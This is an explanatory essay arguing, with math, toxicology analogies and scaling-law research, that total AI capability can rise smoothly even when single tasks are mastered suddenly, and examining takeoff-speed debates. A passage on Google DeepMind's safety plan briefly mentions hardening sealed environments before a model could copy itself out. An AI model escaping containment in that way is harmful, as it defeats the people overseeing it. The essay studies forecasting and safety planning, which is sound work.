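# Why total AI capability could rise smoothly even if each task is mastered suddenly

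## What is the argument, and who makes it?

An AI system may fail at a task nearly every time, and its successor a version or two later may succeed nearly every time. Some writers on the future of AI argue that total progress will still look gradual, because different tasks become possible at very different levels of ability. Their argument bears on a long dispute over whether there will be warning before powerful AI arrives.

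Suppose that a single number from 0 to 100 describes how capable a system is, and that each task has a threshold below which the system fails and above which it succeeds. The threshold is 8 for correcting one misspelled name in a program and 15 for summarizing one news article. The other eight tasks, ending with a month-long laboratory project, have thresholds of 27, 31, 44, 52, 60, 71, 83 and 96. A system at level 25 can do two of the ten tasks, one at 50 can do five, and one at 75 can do eight. The system masters each task suddenly, but the total rises by only one task at a time. With a thousand tasks scattered over the same range, each would add a tenth of a percentage point to the share of tasks the system can do, and the steps would be too small to see on a graph.

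If all ten flip points instead lie between 61 and 65, a system at 60 can do none of the tasks and a system at 65 can do all of them. Someone who followed only one task would see a long run of failure and then success in both cases. So the suddenness of one task is poor evidence about how the total rises, which depends on how the flip points are spread. Adding more tasks in the same range would not smooth the rise, since a thousand flip points between 61 and 65 produce the same leap as ten.

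A *task* is a piece of work with a definite standard of success, such as fixing a given bug or drafting a given contract; "programming" is too broad to count. A system's *ability level* is a single number for how capable it is. This is a simplification, because each of two systems may be better than the other at some tasks. Researchers often measure ability on a logarithmic scale of *effective compute*, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that gets the same result with half the computation counts as a doubling. A task's *threshold* is the ability level at which a system goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at it. *Threshold spread* is how far apart different tasks' thresholds are, and *clustering* means that many of them are close together. An *aggregate* is a weighted total over tasks, such as the share of tasks a system can do, with each task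 counted equally or in proportion to what people earn for it.

The underlying dispute is about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated it on a blog. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on each other over decades. Yudkowsky expected a leap lasting somewhere between a few hours and a few years. According to Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano later took up the gradual side, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) forecast that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year.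 Output now takes about 25 years to double, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history.

### Smooth against what?

People in this dispute often have graphs with different horizontal axes in mind. Taken alone, the argument from threshold spread shows only that total capability rises smoothly when plotted against ability.

Smoothness against inputs is a stronger claim, because it requires ability to rise steadily as developers add inputs, chiefly computation, data and research effort. If a new training method suddenly lifted a system from level 40 to level 70, the system would master three of the ten tasks in the first example at once, however well spread their thresholds were. Measuring ability in effective compute hides this a little, because a better method then counts as more effective compute, which moves the jump from the vertical axis to the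 horizontal one.

Progress can still look sudden over calendar time, since inputs need not grow at a steady pace. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), gives a historical example. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers, short of money and somewhat set in their habits, kept using machines that ran about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). After 1990 the power available to each AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text and recognize speech. Plotted by year, this progress is flat for thirty years and then rises sharply, but plotted against the computing power AI programs used, it might show no break.

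The distortion could go in the opposite direction for the future. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimates how much more effective compute developers would need to go from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could perform all of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, though he finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible and says that the evidence informs the choice only weakly. This is in effect a guess at the threshold spread for the harder four-fifths of cognitive work.

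At half an order of magnitude a year, going from 20% to 100% of cognitive work would take eight years. In Davidson's simulation, the median time is about three years, because AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI, which speeds up the growth of inputs. One run in ten takes less than ten months, and one in ten takes more than twelve years. Total capability could therefore follow an unbroken curve against effective compute and still go from 20% to 100% within four years. The simulation is not evidence that the curve is unbroken, because Davidson assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research effort.

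### Rising water

Moravec's article also contains an early picture of spread-out thresholds. He describes human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computer performance is water slowly flooding this landscape. The water covered the lowlands half a century before he wrote, driving out human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by 1998. He expected the peaks to be submerged within another half century.

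The heights on this map represent how good people are at each task, not how hard the task is in itself. Moravec held that the potential of computers extends evenly over all tasks, while people are strong where survival long depended on it and weak elsewhere. Such uneven ability is a reason to expect the heights to vary widely. A place floods when computers overtake people at that task. Moravec put people's general-purpose calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS and the computer power needed to match the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, which leaves at least fourteen orders of magnitude between the lowest ground and the summit. He reached the rough estimate for the brain by comparing the retina with robot vision programs and scaling up by volume. He also listed what computer vision could do at each level of power. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 100 it could follow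 a road, and at 10,000 it could find objects in clutter.

Moravec doesn't discuss how abruptly any one spot goes under or explain why the land should slope, and both points matter here. If a broad plateau lay somewhere below the peaks, steadily rising water would cover all of it at almost the same moment, and people living there would experience a sudden flood. The flooding in Moravec's picture is gradual because he drew foothills and mountains.

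AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, comes closer to stating the argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of things people can do. The page measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate one advance delivers at once. Jumps of more than about ten years seem rare in the history of technology; AI Impacts had verified around five. The page then reviews reasons AGI might be an exception.

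One of them is the "human-competition threshold". A machine that improves little by little must at some point go from slightly worse than a person to slightly better. Since people do most of the world's valuable work, crossing that point might release a great deal of value at once. AI Impacts answers that no such single point exists. People differ in skill, so "competing with humans" covers a range. Even against one person, the gap varies from task to task, and an employer can divide the work between them, so the machine takes over some tasks early and others late.

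This is a brief version of the threshold-spread argument. AI Impacts asserts that the gap varies but does not say by how much, and the argument depends on that amount. It says it would change its mind if there were evidence that the human range is very narrow in some dimension of cognitive ability that matters everywhere. If nearly all work drew on one such skill, and people were nearly alike in it, a machine that reached the human level in that skill would become competitive at a great many tasks at once.

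The same page also describes how uneven skills can make progress less smooth. Differences between skills spread out gains in total capability when each skill serves its own task, but when one job requires all of the skills, the weakest holds back the rest. For example, a self-driving car may need a minimum level of every driving skill before anyone allows it on the road, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could then jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts thinks the effect is usually small, partly because people can supply the skills a machine lacks, but it admits that some strengths, such as a computer's speed, cannot be transferred to a human driver.

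Christiano reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. His main argument is that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build the slightly worse version first, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already change the world. This assumes that small differences in design make small differences in usefulness. It therefore assumes the smoothness in total capability that the threshold-spread argument tries to explain, and it does not require tasks to have scattered thresholds. Christiano also considers the idea that understanding "clicks", so that a system passes quickly from understanding little of the world to understanding nearly all of it. In that case, the thresholds for nearly all tasks would cluster together. He says he does not yet understand the argument for this and is unsure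 whether it has any merit.

In the exchange that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Yudkowsky points to the step from chimpanzees to humans. Evolution had selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but they turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering and much else that no ancestor had done. He expects AI to come upon this kind of generality too, and then to improve itself. He allows that progress may look gradual in hindsight to someone who has found the right quantity to graph, but he thinks it need not look gradual at the time by the measures people care about.

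Christiano answers that evolution did not select for engineering ability, whereas AI companies are trying to produce useful systems and will pick up any improvement early if it takes few resources. That seems a good reason to doubt that a general skill needing few resources will go unnoticed for years. It is a weaker reason for doubt about a skill that needs many resources, which every laboratory wants but none can yet build. For that case, Christiano relies on history, in which he sees few technologies that had to wait for a single missing ingredient.

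### What a safety plan needs

The question matters in practice because a developer that expects gradual progress can test its precautions on weaker systems and correct them before stronger ones exist, while one that expects a leap must have them all ready beforehand, without trial and error.

Google DeepMind bases its safety planning on the expectation of gradual progress. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list "approximate continuity" among five core assumptions. They expect general AI capabilities to scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps. They don't assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time, since AI that automates AI research could make it very fast. If the assumption holds, the company can prepare for the capabilities that the next several increases in scale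 might bring and leave more distant ones for later. For example, it can strengthen the sealed environments in which it runs models before any model can copy itself out. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins have to be, and in the extreme case adequate protection becomes impractical.

The plan allows for some surprise jumps in capability, within limits. A jump must not be so large that a model goes in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, because the harms that worry the authors most involve complex plans, which require reliability. Jumps must not come so often that emergency responses become too expensive. They also must not be too general. If a model suddenly improves at one narrow thing, other weaknesses will probably still stop it from finishing real work.

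The limit on generality would hold if task thresholds were spread out, but not if they clustered. The threshold-spread argument doesn't establish the limit on size, because it assumes that single tasks are mastered suddenly. A smooth rise in total capability is little comfort if one of those tasks is dangerous. Shah and colleagues therefore need a separate claim, that performance on a single task almost never goes from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling.

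Their argument about total capability starts with the amount of effort going into AI. When thousands of researchers work on a goal, they divide it into many subproblems. Some are substitutes, meaning that progress on one can stand in for progress on another, as when several independent tricks each make training cheaper. Overall progress is then the sum of many contributions. The authors expect these to be at least partly uncorrelated, so good and bad luck tend to cancel and a breakthrough on one subproblem moves the sum only slightly. Other subproblems are complements, where solving one is of little use without solving the rest. For example, better planning does little for an agent that keeps forgetting its instructions. Solving one complement doesn't cause a leap, because another becomes the bottleneck.

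Both halves of the argument are sound as far as they go, but each overlooks a way that a single advance could make total capability jump. If one underlying skill feeds many of the contributions, they are no longer uncorrelated and will rise together. When the pieces are complements, the reasoning covers a breakthrough on any piece except the one holding back the rest. Solving that one makes progress jump until the next weakness limits it, which may or may not happen soon.

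The authors find threshold effects the most compelling argument for future jumps. For example, a certain level of coherence in reasoning might unlock qualitatively different capabilities "all at once". A precedent is chain-of-thought prompting, the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps, which begins to help only once models are large enough. But the authors point out that this threshold marks only where the technique overtakes ordinary prompting, and that aggregate performance with the technique improves smoothly with scale. They also note that discontinuous progress is rare in other fields that have threshold effects, so they expect crossing a threshold in AI to have minimal impact. This second point is an inference from other technologies, and how far it applies to AI depends on whether those technologies ever had so many uses that depended on a single skill.

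## When does averaging many sharp thresholds give a smooth curve?

The total rises smoothly when no short stretch of the ability scale contains the thresholds of tasks that make up a large share of the total weight. This follows from simple arithmetic, which toxicologists were already using in the 1930s to study poisoned insects.

Give each task a weight $w_i$ and a threshold $\theta_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose for now that a system always fails at a task below its threshold and always succeeds at or above it. At ability level $c$, the aggregate $A(c)$ is then the total weight of the tasks whose thresholds are no higher than $c$:

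$$A(c) = \sum_{i:\,\theta_i \le c} w_i$$

Statisticians call this function the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. When ability grows from one level to another, the total rises by the combined weight of the tasks whose thresholds lie between the two. The total jumps at a given level only if tasks with that exact threshold carry some weight, and the size of the jump is that weight. This is true whatever the reason each task has a sharp threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, applies the same sum to skills, treating a model's total error as roughly the combined frequency of the skills it has not yet learned. That error can fall smoothly if the frequencies follow a power law.

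In a typical toxicity test, an experimenter gives batches of insects different doses of a poison and counts the dead. Each insect either dies or survives, yet the share that dies rises along an S-shaped curve as the dose increases. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, interpreted this curve as describing how much individuals vary. Every insect has a smallest dose that will kill it, and a given dose kills every insect whose lethal dose is at or below it. The death rate is therefore the cumulative distribution of the lethal doses. Replacing insects with tasks and dose with ability gives the formula above.

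The toxicologists also had to abandon the idea of a single threshold. Finney's textbook *Probit Analysis* (1952) quotes Trevan's 1927 complaint about the term "minimal lethal dose". Taken literally, the term implied that one dose would kill most animals of a species while a slightly smaller one would kill none. Trevan preferred to report the dose that kills half of them. AI Impacts objects to a single human-competition threshold for much the same reason.

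Finney points out that the dose that kills half a population is not enough to describe a poison. Two poisons may share that dose, but a small increase will kill many more animals with the poison for which the animals' tolerances lie closer together. Similarly, a forecast of when AI will be able to do half of all tasks leaves open whether most of the other half will follow in one year or in twenty.

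### How much can one release unlock?

Suppose that the thresholds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, on a logarithmic scale of effective compute. Their standard deviation, σ, measures the threshold spread: about two-thirds of the tasks have thresholds within one σ of the middle. Suppose also that each new release has half an order of magnitude more effective compute than the last, or about 3.2 times as much. The largest possible gain comes from a release that starts a quarter of an order of magnitude below the middle of the bell and ends a quarter above it. The share of all tasks that it adds is

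$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.25}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean.

| Threshold spread (σ, orders of magnitude) | Most that one release can add | Releases needed to go from 10% to 90% of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | about 10 |
| 1 | 20% | about 5 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 2 or 3 |
| 0.2 | 79% | about 1 |

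These shares are upper limits. With a spread of 0.2, if a release happened to land exactly in the middle of the bell, it and the next release would each add about 49% of the tasks, which most people would find almost as abrupt as one larger jump.

Tom Davidson's guesses about the distance from 20% to 100% of cognitive work roughly indicate which row applies. A bell curve never quite reaches 100%, but if 99% counts as all of the work, his best guess of four orders of magnitude implies a spread of about 1.3, and one release could add at most 16% of the work. His low guess of one order of magnitude implies a spread of about 0.3 and a largest gain of 57%. With his high guess of eight, the largest gain is 8%. So the range he finds plausible runs from very gradual progress to something close to a sudden jump.

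A curve can be both smooth and steep. Finney describes an experiment in which Martin sprayed aphids with the insecticide rotenone, about fifty at each of five concentrations. The spray killed or crippled 12% of them at 2.6 milligrams per litre, 33% at 3.8, 52% at 5.1, 86% at 7.7 and 88% at 10.2. The rise looks gradual on a graph because Martin raised the concentration by a factor of only about 1.4 at a time. But the figures imply that the aphids' tolerances had a standard deviation of only about a quarter of an order of magnitude, not far from the bottom row of the table. If he had raised the concentration by a factor of 3.2 instead, he could have gone from killing or crippling a sixth of the aphids to five-sixths in a single step. Whether AI progress looks gradual from one release to the next likewise depends on how far apart the releases are.

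The bell curve is itself an assumption. Finney compares it with two other symmetrical curves and finds that it would take a very large body of data to tell them apart, since they differ mainly at the extremes. For tasks, the bigger worry is that the thresholds may not form a single hump. If 40% of the tasks shared one threshold and the rest scattered widely on both sides of it, the standard deviation over all tasks could still be 2, but one release could add about 45% of the tasks instead of the 10% given in the table. The standard deviation is therefore a useful summary only if the distribution has no such spike. In general, the most that one release can add is the largest share of thresholds found in any stretch of the scale as long as that release.

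### More tasks, and heavier ones

A hundred thresholds drawn at random from a bell curve will be unevenly spaced, so the actual total rises in irregular steps around the smooth curve. With more tasks, the total follows the curve more closely. If the tasks have equal weights and the thresholds are independent draws, there is at least a 95% chance that the total stays within about 1.36/√n of the smooth curve everywhere, where n is the number of tasks. That is about 14 percentage points for 100 tasks and 1.4 points for 10,000. Adding tasks does not make the curve less steep, however. With a spread of 0.2, one release can still add 79% of the tasks.

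Adding tasks also does little to smooth the curve if one task carries much of the weight. A sharp task with 30% of the weight makes a 30% jump, however finely the other 70% is divided. Even with millions of other tasks, the total would be about as ragged as a total of eleven equal tasks. Splitting the heavy task into parts would smooth the jump only if the parts are useful separately, as when a system drafts half the clauses of a contract and a lawyer writes the rest.

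### Spread out, not independent

How total capability responds to a given growth in ability depends only on where the tasks' thresholds lie. The thresholds can be far apart even if the tasks are not independent. Shah and colleagues expect research contributions to be independent, which would make ability itself grow steadily.

Suppose a rack holds a hundred weights, from 1 to 100 kilograms. A person who slowly gets stronger will become able to lift one more weight at a time, even though lifting every weight depends on the same ability, strength. Now suppose there are a hundred unrelated feats, each of which needs a strength of between 50 and 51 kilograms. The person would master all of them at nearly the same moment, even if the thresholds were independent of one another within that range.

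A statistical model of AI test scores has the same structure as the rack of weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each AI model $m$ a single capability number $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and predicts the score as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = S\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The slope $\alpha_b$ reflects how much the tasks on that benchmark differ in difficulty: the more they differ, the gentler the slope. Every task in this model draws on one and the same ability, and the scores still rise smoothly. The single ability is a simplification, chosen because it makes the simplest possible framework, and it fits badly with tasks that need several skills at once. But it is enough to show that a smooth total doesn't require independent tasks.

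Dependence between thresholds makes the average curve less smooth when it brings the thresholds close together. Finney warns that insects from the same brood are likely to be more alike in tolerance than insects from different broods, so if each batch comes from one brood, its members will tend to live or die together. In the extreme case, a whole batch is no more informative than one insect. Similarly, if a benchmark's questions are all variations on a few templates, its score could jump from one model release to the next even though the thresholds of tasks in general are widely spread.

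Errors can also be shared across tasks. Suppose every threshold is one order of magnitude higher than people think. The whole curve then moves right by one order of magnitude, which delays mastery of every task by two releases but doesn't make the curve any steeper.

Uncertainty about a shared error can make a forecast smooth even when the forecaster expects a sudden jump. Suppose she is sure that the thresholds cluster tightly, with a spread of 0.2, but is uncertain about the cluster's position by two orders of magnitude. If she averages over all the possible positions, her expected curve gains at most 10% of tasks per release. Yet in every future included in that average, most of the tasks are mastered within one or two releases. A smooth forecast can therefore mean either that she expects gradual progress or that she expects a jump but doesn't know when.

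### Speed over time

To get from ability to the calendar, multiply two quantities:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(c) \times \frac{dc}{dt}$$

Here f(c) is the density of thresholds at the current ability level, in share of tasks per order of magnitude. The term dc/dt is how fast ability is growing. With a spread of 2, the density in the middle of the bell curve is about 0.2, so if ability grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the total rises about 10 percentage points a year.

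Suppose the total instead rises at 40 points a year. The thresholds might be clustered, since a spread of 0.5 would quadruple their density. Or the spread might still be 2, with ability growing four times as fast, at two orders of magnitude a year, which is roughly what Davidson expects once AI systems do much of the research. A fast rise over time is therefore weak evidence of clustering unless one knows how fast ability was growing. A slow rise doesn't rule out clustering either, because if ability grows slowly, even tightly clustered thresholds could take many years to cross.

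To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs a measure of ability that doesn't come from the total. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* infers each model's capability from its benchmark scores, but the distance between two levels on such a scale is partly a convention. Someone could stretch the part of the scale where many thresholds bunch together until they no longer seemed bunched. This would lower f(c) and raise dc/dt by the same factor, so the total would still rise at the same speed over time. Claims about clustering are therefore most meaningful when the scale is an input such as computation, which developers can count without looking at what the system can do.

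### What a smooth total leaves open

So far every task has flipped at a single point. In practice a system's success rate on a task climbs over some range of ability, and this climb can be described by a small bell curve of its own, with the threshold at its centre and a standard deviation that measures its width. The aggregate is then the average of many such climbs, and the variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{thresholds}}^2 + \text{average of } (\text{task width})^2$$

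The widths of individual thresholds hardly matter when the thresholds are widely spread, but they matter a great deal when the thresholds cluster. With a spread of 2, increasing the width from 0 to 0.5 raises the total's standard deviation only from 2 to 2.06, and the most that one release can add stays near 10%. With a spread of 0.2, the same increase raises the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.54, and the most that one release can add falls from 79% to 36%.

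The average can thus be smooth even when the thresholds have almost no spread, if each task is learned gradually. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of learning in real-world environments, includes a theorem about this case, in which each task has its own S-shaped curve. Averaging over many tasks smooths out their irregularities, and the average follows a single curve of the same form if the tasks' midpoints and speeds are closely aligned. An average that fits one S-curve therefore doesn't prove that the thresholds are far apart.

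The total depends only on the sum of the two variances, so we can't work out either variance from it alone. A total standard deviation of 1 could come from perfectly sharp tasks whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 1, or from tasks that share the same threshold but each take more than two orders of magnitude to go from a 10% to a 90% success rate.

Psychologists ran into this problem when they averaged the progress of many learners. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015) notes that W. K. Estes warned early on that an average curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* describes the rules Estes published in 1956 for telling which curves keep their shape when averaged. Straight lines and quadratics do, because each quantity that differs between learners is either a term on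 its own or multiplies something that is the same for everyone. The average of many steps in different places is not a step, because the threshold that differs between learners is inside the function, where it sets the position of the step.

Smith and Ell simulate 50 learners who each guess at random until a moment of insight and are almost always right from then on. These moments are scattered widely over 100 short blocks of trials, so the average accuracy rises steadily from beginning to end even though each learner improves suddenly. The simulation in *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* has a similar result and closely matches data that Hayes collected in 1953 from rats learning to tell different brightnesses apart. *Revisiting Hebb*, a review of research on how people learn a list through repetition, points out that the usual evidence for gradual learning is still an average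 over participants, which does not guarantee that any of them learns gradually.

Hayes's remedy was to line learners up by when each began to succeed, and then average their results. When Smith and Ell did this for people learning to sort striped patterns by a rule, accuracy jumped by 40 percentage points between one block of six trials and the next. Lining people up at the start of a successful run could exaggerate the jump, because by definition they did worse just before it. Smith and Ell checked this by simulating 676 kinds of learner whose true ability they knew, and found that almost none of the jump came from the alignment. Researchers could do the same for AI systems by lining tasks up at the release that first solved each one reliably, but they would need separate results for every task and a similar check.

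Averaging over training runs raises the same difficulty. In experiments on artificial tasks, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that a model's performance depends partly on chance in training. As models get larger, the distribution of results over many runs shifts gradually, but a developer who trains only one model at each size can see a sudden jump. So a task's success curve may look gradual partly because luck varies between training runs.

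Newman and McCloskey (2000), in *The Individual Tolerance Concept Is Not the Sole Explanation*, point out that repeated exposure can test whether thresholds are real. An S-shaped death curve might arise because animals differ in tolerance, or because all have the same chance of dying at a given dose. If a dose kills half the animals and tolerances are fixed, the survivors can withstand the same dose again, so hardly any die the second time. If all have the same chance of dying, each repeat of the dose kills half of the remaining animals.

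Researchers put the same 40 zebrafish into an anaesthetic five times, a week apart, and timed how long each took to become stupefied. After adjustments for body weight and for differences between trials, the variance between fish was 0.220 on a logarithmic scale, and the remaining variance was 0.084. Most of the variation therefore came from lasting differences between individuals. In salt water, however, mosquitofish that had already survived a deadly concentration had no statistically significant advantage in survival time the next time over fish exposed only to a harmless one, and chance clearly played a large part. A third experiment, with the poison pentachlorophenol, also did not support the idea that individuals have fixed tolerances.

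The AI equivalent is to run one system on the same tasks many times. A system that scores 50% on a single attempt may always solve the same half of the tasks and fail the rest, or it may solve every task half the time. Given five independent attempts at each task and a reliable way to recognize a correct answer, the first kind of system would still solve only 50% of the tasks, while the second would solve about 97%.

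## Do neural networks learn abrupt skills that add up to a smooth total?

Neural networks trained on artificial problems made up of many separate skills learn each skill abruptly, while their total error falls smoothly. The spacing between the skills' thresholds determines the shape of that fall. Tests on real language models mostly support this, but they measure how well a model predicts text, which can improve even as the model gets worse at a particular task.

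### Common skills first

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Researchers call its average error at this the *loss*. As developers add data, training time or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the loss falls roughly as a power law, which means that multiplying one of these quantities by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. But particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed one explanation for both facts.

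"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or *quanta*, such as a single fact or a rule of arithmetic, and that a network either has a piece or lacks it. It also assumes that networks learn the most useful pieces first, and that how often text calls for each piece follows a power law, with a few very common pieces and a long tail of rare ones.

Number the skills from the most common to the rarest, and let skill $k$ come up with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where α is a positive number. Suppose also that lacking a skill costs the same amount of loss each time it comes up. Once a network has learned the first $n$ skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

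$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss of a network that has every skill. With α = 1, the second skill comes up a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often. A network with the first 10 skills has 5.8% of the removable loss left, and one with the first 100 has 0.6% left, so learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining removable loss to about a tenth. The 101st skill removes about 0.006% of the original removable loss.

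To derive thresholds from this, Michaud and colleagues suppose that a network must train on a fixed number of examples of a skill before learning it, so a skill that is a hundred times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. With $D$ examples, the number of skills learned grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and the removable loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. The thresholds differ only because some skills are more common than others. If all skills were equally common, the network would learn them all at about the same time, and the loss would barely change before falling suddenly.

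Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a network twice as large has room for twice as many skills. If all skills were equally common, the loss would then fall in a straight line as the network grew, because a smaller network would have room for only some of them. The same set of skills could therefore make the loss drop suddenly as data increases but gradually as the network grows.

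*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the model's derivation to explain why the benefit of a larger language model depends on how much unique text there is, since repeating text doesn't supply any new rare skills.

### A test with 500 small puzzles

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 zeros and ones. Exactly one of the first 500 digits is a 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. Each subtask has its own three positions among the last 100 digits, and the answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The network has to learn which positions matter. Knowing two of the three digits doesn't help predict the answer, so the problem leaves little room for partial success. The researchers set α to 0.4, which made the most common subtask about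 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

Researchers trained small networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss over all subtasks followed a power law. Each subtask also had a rough threshold for data and for network size, below which networks failed and above which they succeeded.

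Learning time increased more slowly than the theory predicted as subtasks became rarer, scaling as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. This implies that the thresholds of the 500 subtasks span about 3.1 orders of magnitude of training time instead of 3.8. The loss therefore fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29.

Part of the reason is probably the optimizer, the rule that turns a network's errors into adjustments of its parameters. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, and found that the rare one took only about twice as long to learn. They used an optimizer called Adam, which rescales its steps. Errors on the common task dominate at first and determine the direction of nearly every step, but once the network has mastered that task, the rare one gets steps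 of almost full size. The network therefore learns the skills one after another, but closer together than their frequencies alone would suggest, so threshold spread measured in training time depends partly on the training method.

### Networks with exact solutions

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) study a model simple enough to solve with pen and paper. The model is given a function for each skill and only has to learn how strongly to use it. That strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, which imitates a two-layer network. Both numbers start near zero, and each grows faster as the other gets larger, so the skill barely improves for a long time and then improves quickly. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) contrast this with a model that has only one adjustable number per skill and starts improving immediately.

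As a fraction of full strength, skill $k$ after training time $T$ stands at

$$r_k(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{r_0} - 1\right)e^{-c\,p_k T}}$$

where $r_0$ is the starting fraction, $p_k$ is the skill's frequency and $c$ is a constant. Frequency and time appear only as a product, so a skill that is half as common traces the same S-curve in twice the time. If a skill starts at a thousandth of full strength, it goes from 10% to 90% while the training time roughly doubles. That is narrow compared with frequencies that differ by a factor of thousands. If the frequencies were all equal, every skill would take off at once.

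From this solution Nam and colleagues derived how the loss falls with each resource when the others are plentiful:

| What limits the network | The loss falls as | Increase needed to halve it if α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training time $T$ | $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ | 4 times |
| Data $D$ | $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ | 4 times |
| Parameters $N$ | $N^{-\alpha}$ | 2 times |
| Computation $N \times T$, divided in the best way | $(NT)^{-\alpha/(\alpha+2)}$ | 8 times |

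The last row combines two of the others. To halve the loss, the network needs twice as many parameters, to hold twice as many skills, and four times the training time, to learn the rarest of them. The computation threshold for the thousandth skill is therefore a billion times the threshold for the first.

Nam and colleagues compared the formula with an ordinary two-layer network by adjusting one number so that the formula fitted the network's learning of a single skill. The formula then predicted fairly well when the network would learn each of five skills as training time, data or width increased. Five skills are too few to make a smooth total, so this tests how far apart the thresholds lie, not whether many abrupt steps average out into a smooth curve.

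The skills in this solvable model cannot interfere with one another, because Nam and colleagues built them to be separate. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a model in which interference is possible. A "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network with many neurons, each of which responds to its own direction in the input and contributes with its own strength. Several teacher neurons can influence the same student neuron, and student neurons affect one another through the shared error. The proof shows that this interference stays negligible if the student's weights start out small enough. Once the student has matched a teacher neuron, that neuron no longer contributes to the error, and the student has only the others left to learn.

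The student learns each teacher neuron around a critical time, going from almost no progress slightly before it to nearly finished slightly after. If the strength of the $p$-th neuron is proportional to $p^{-\beta}$, with β above one half, the student learns it at a time proportional to $p^{\beta}$, and the total loss falls as $t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$ until the student runs out of neurons. With β = 1, the loss is proportional to $1/t$.

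Here the learning times are spread out because the teacher neurons differ in strength. Ren and colleagues note that if the strengths differ only by a constant factor, however many neurons there are, the learning times are too close together to produce a power law. If the strengths were equal, the learning times would differ only because of the student's random starting position. The theorem covers an idealized case, with random bell-curve inputs and teacher neurons at right angles to one another. It proves that the mechanism can work in a network that has to discover its skills, but not that language has the right spread of strengths.

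### Skills that depend on one another

Michaud and colleagues treated skills as independent and said that a hierarchy might be more realistic. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, built a hierarchy from parity puzzles. They began with 64 unrelated tasks, and the total loss fell over a span 22.6 times as broad as the fall in the median task. They then made 32 tasks that each combine a private parity with a shared one. The answer is 1 unless both parities are 1, so a network that knows only the private parity can answer half the cases correctly and must guess the rest. In one task they followed closely, the loss levelled off at precisely the value this implies, then collapsed when the network learned the shared parity.

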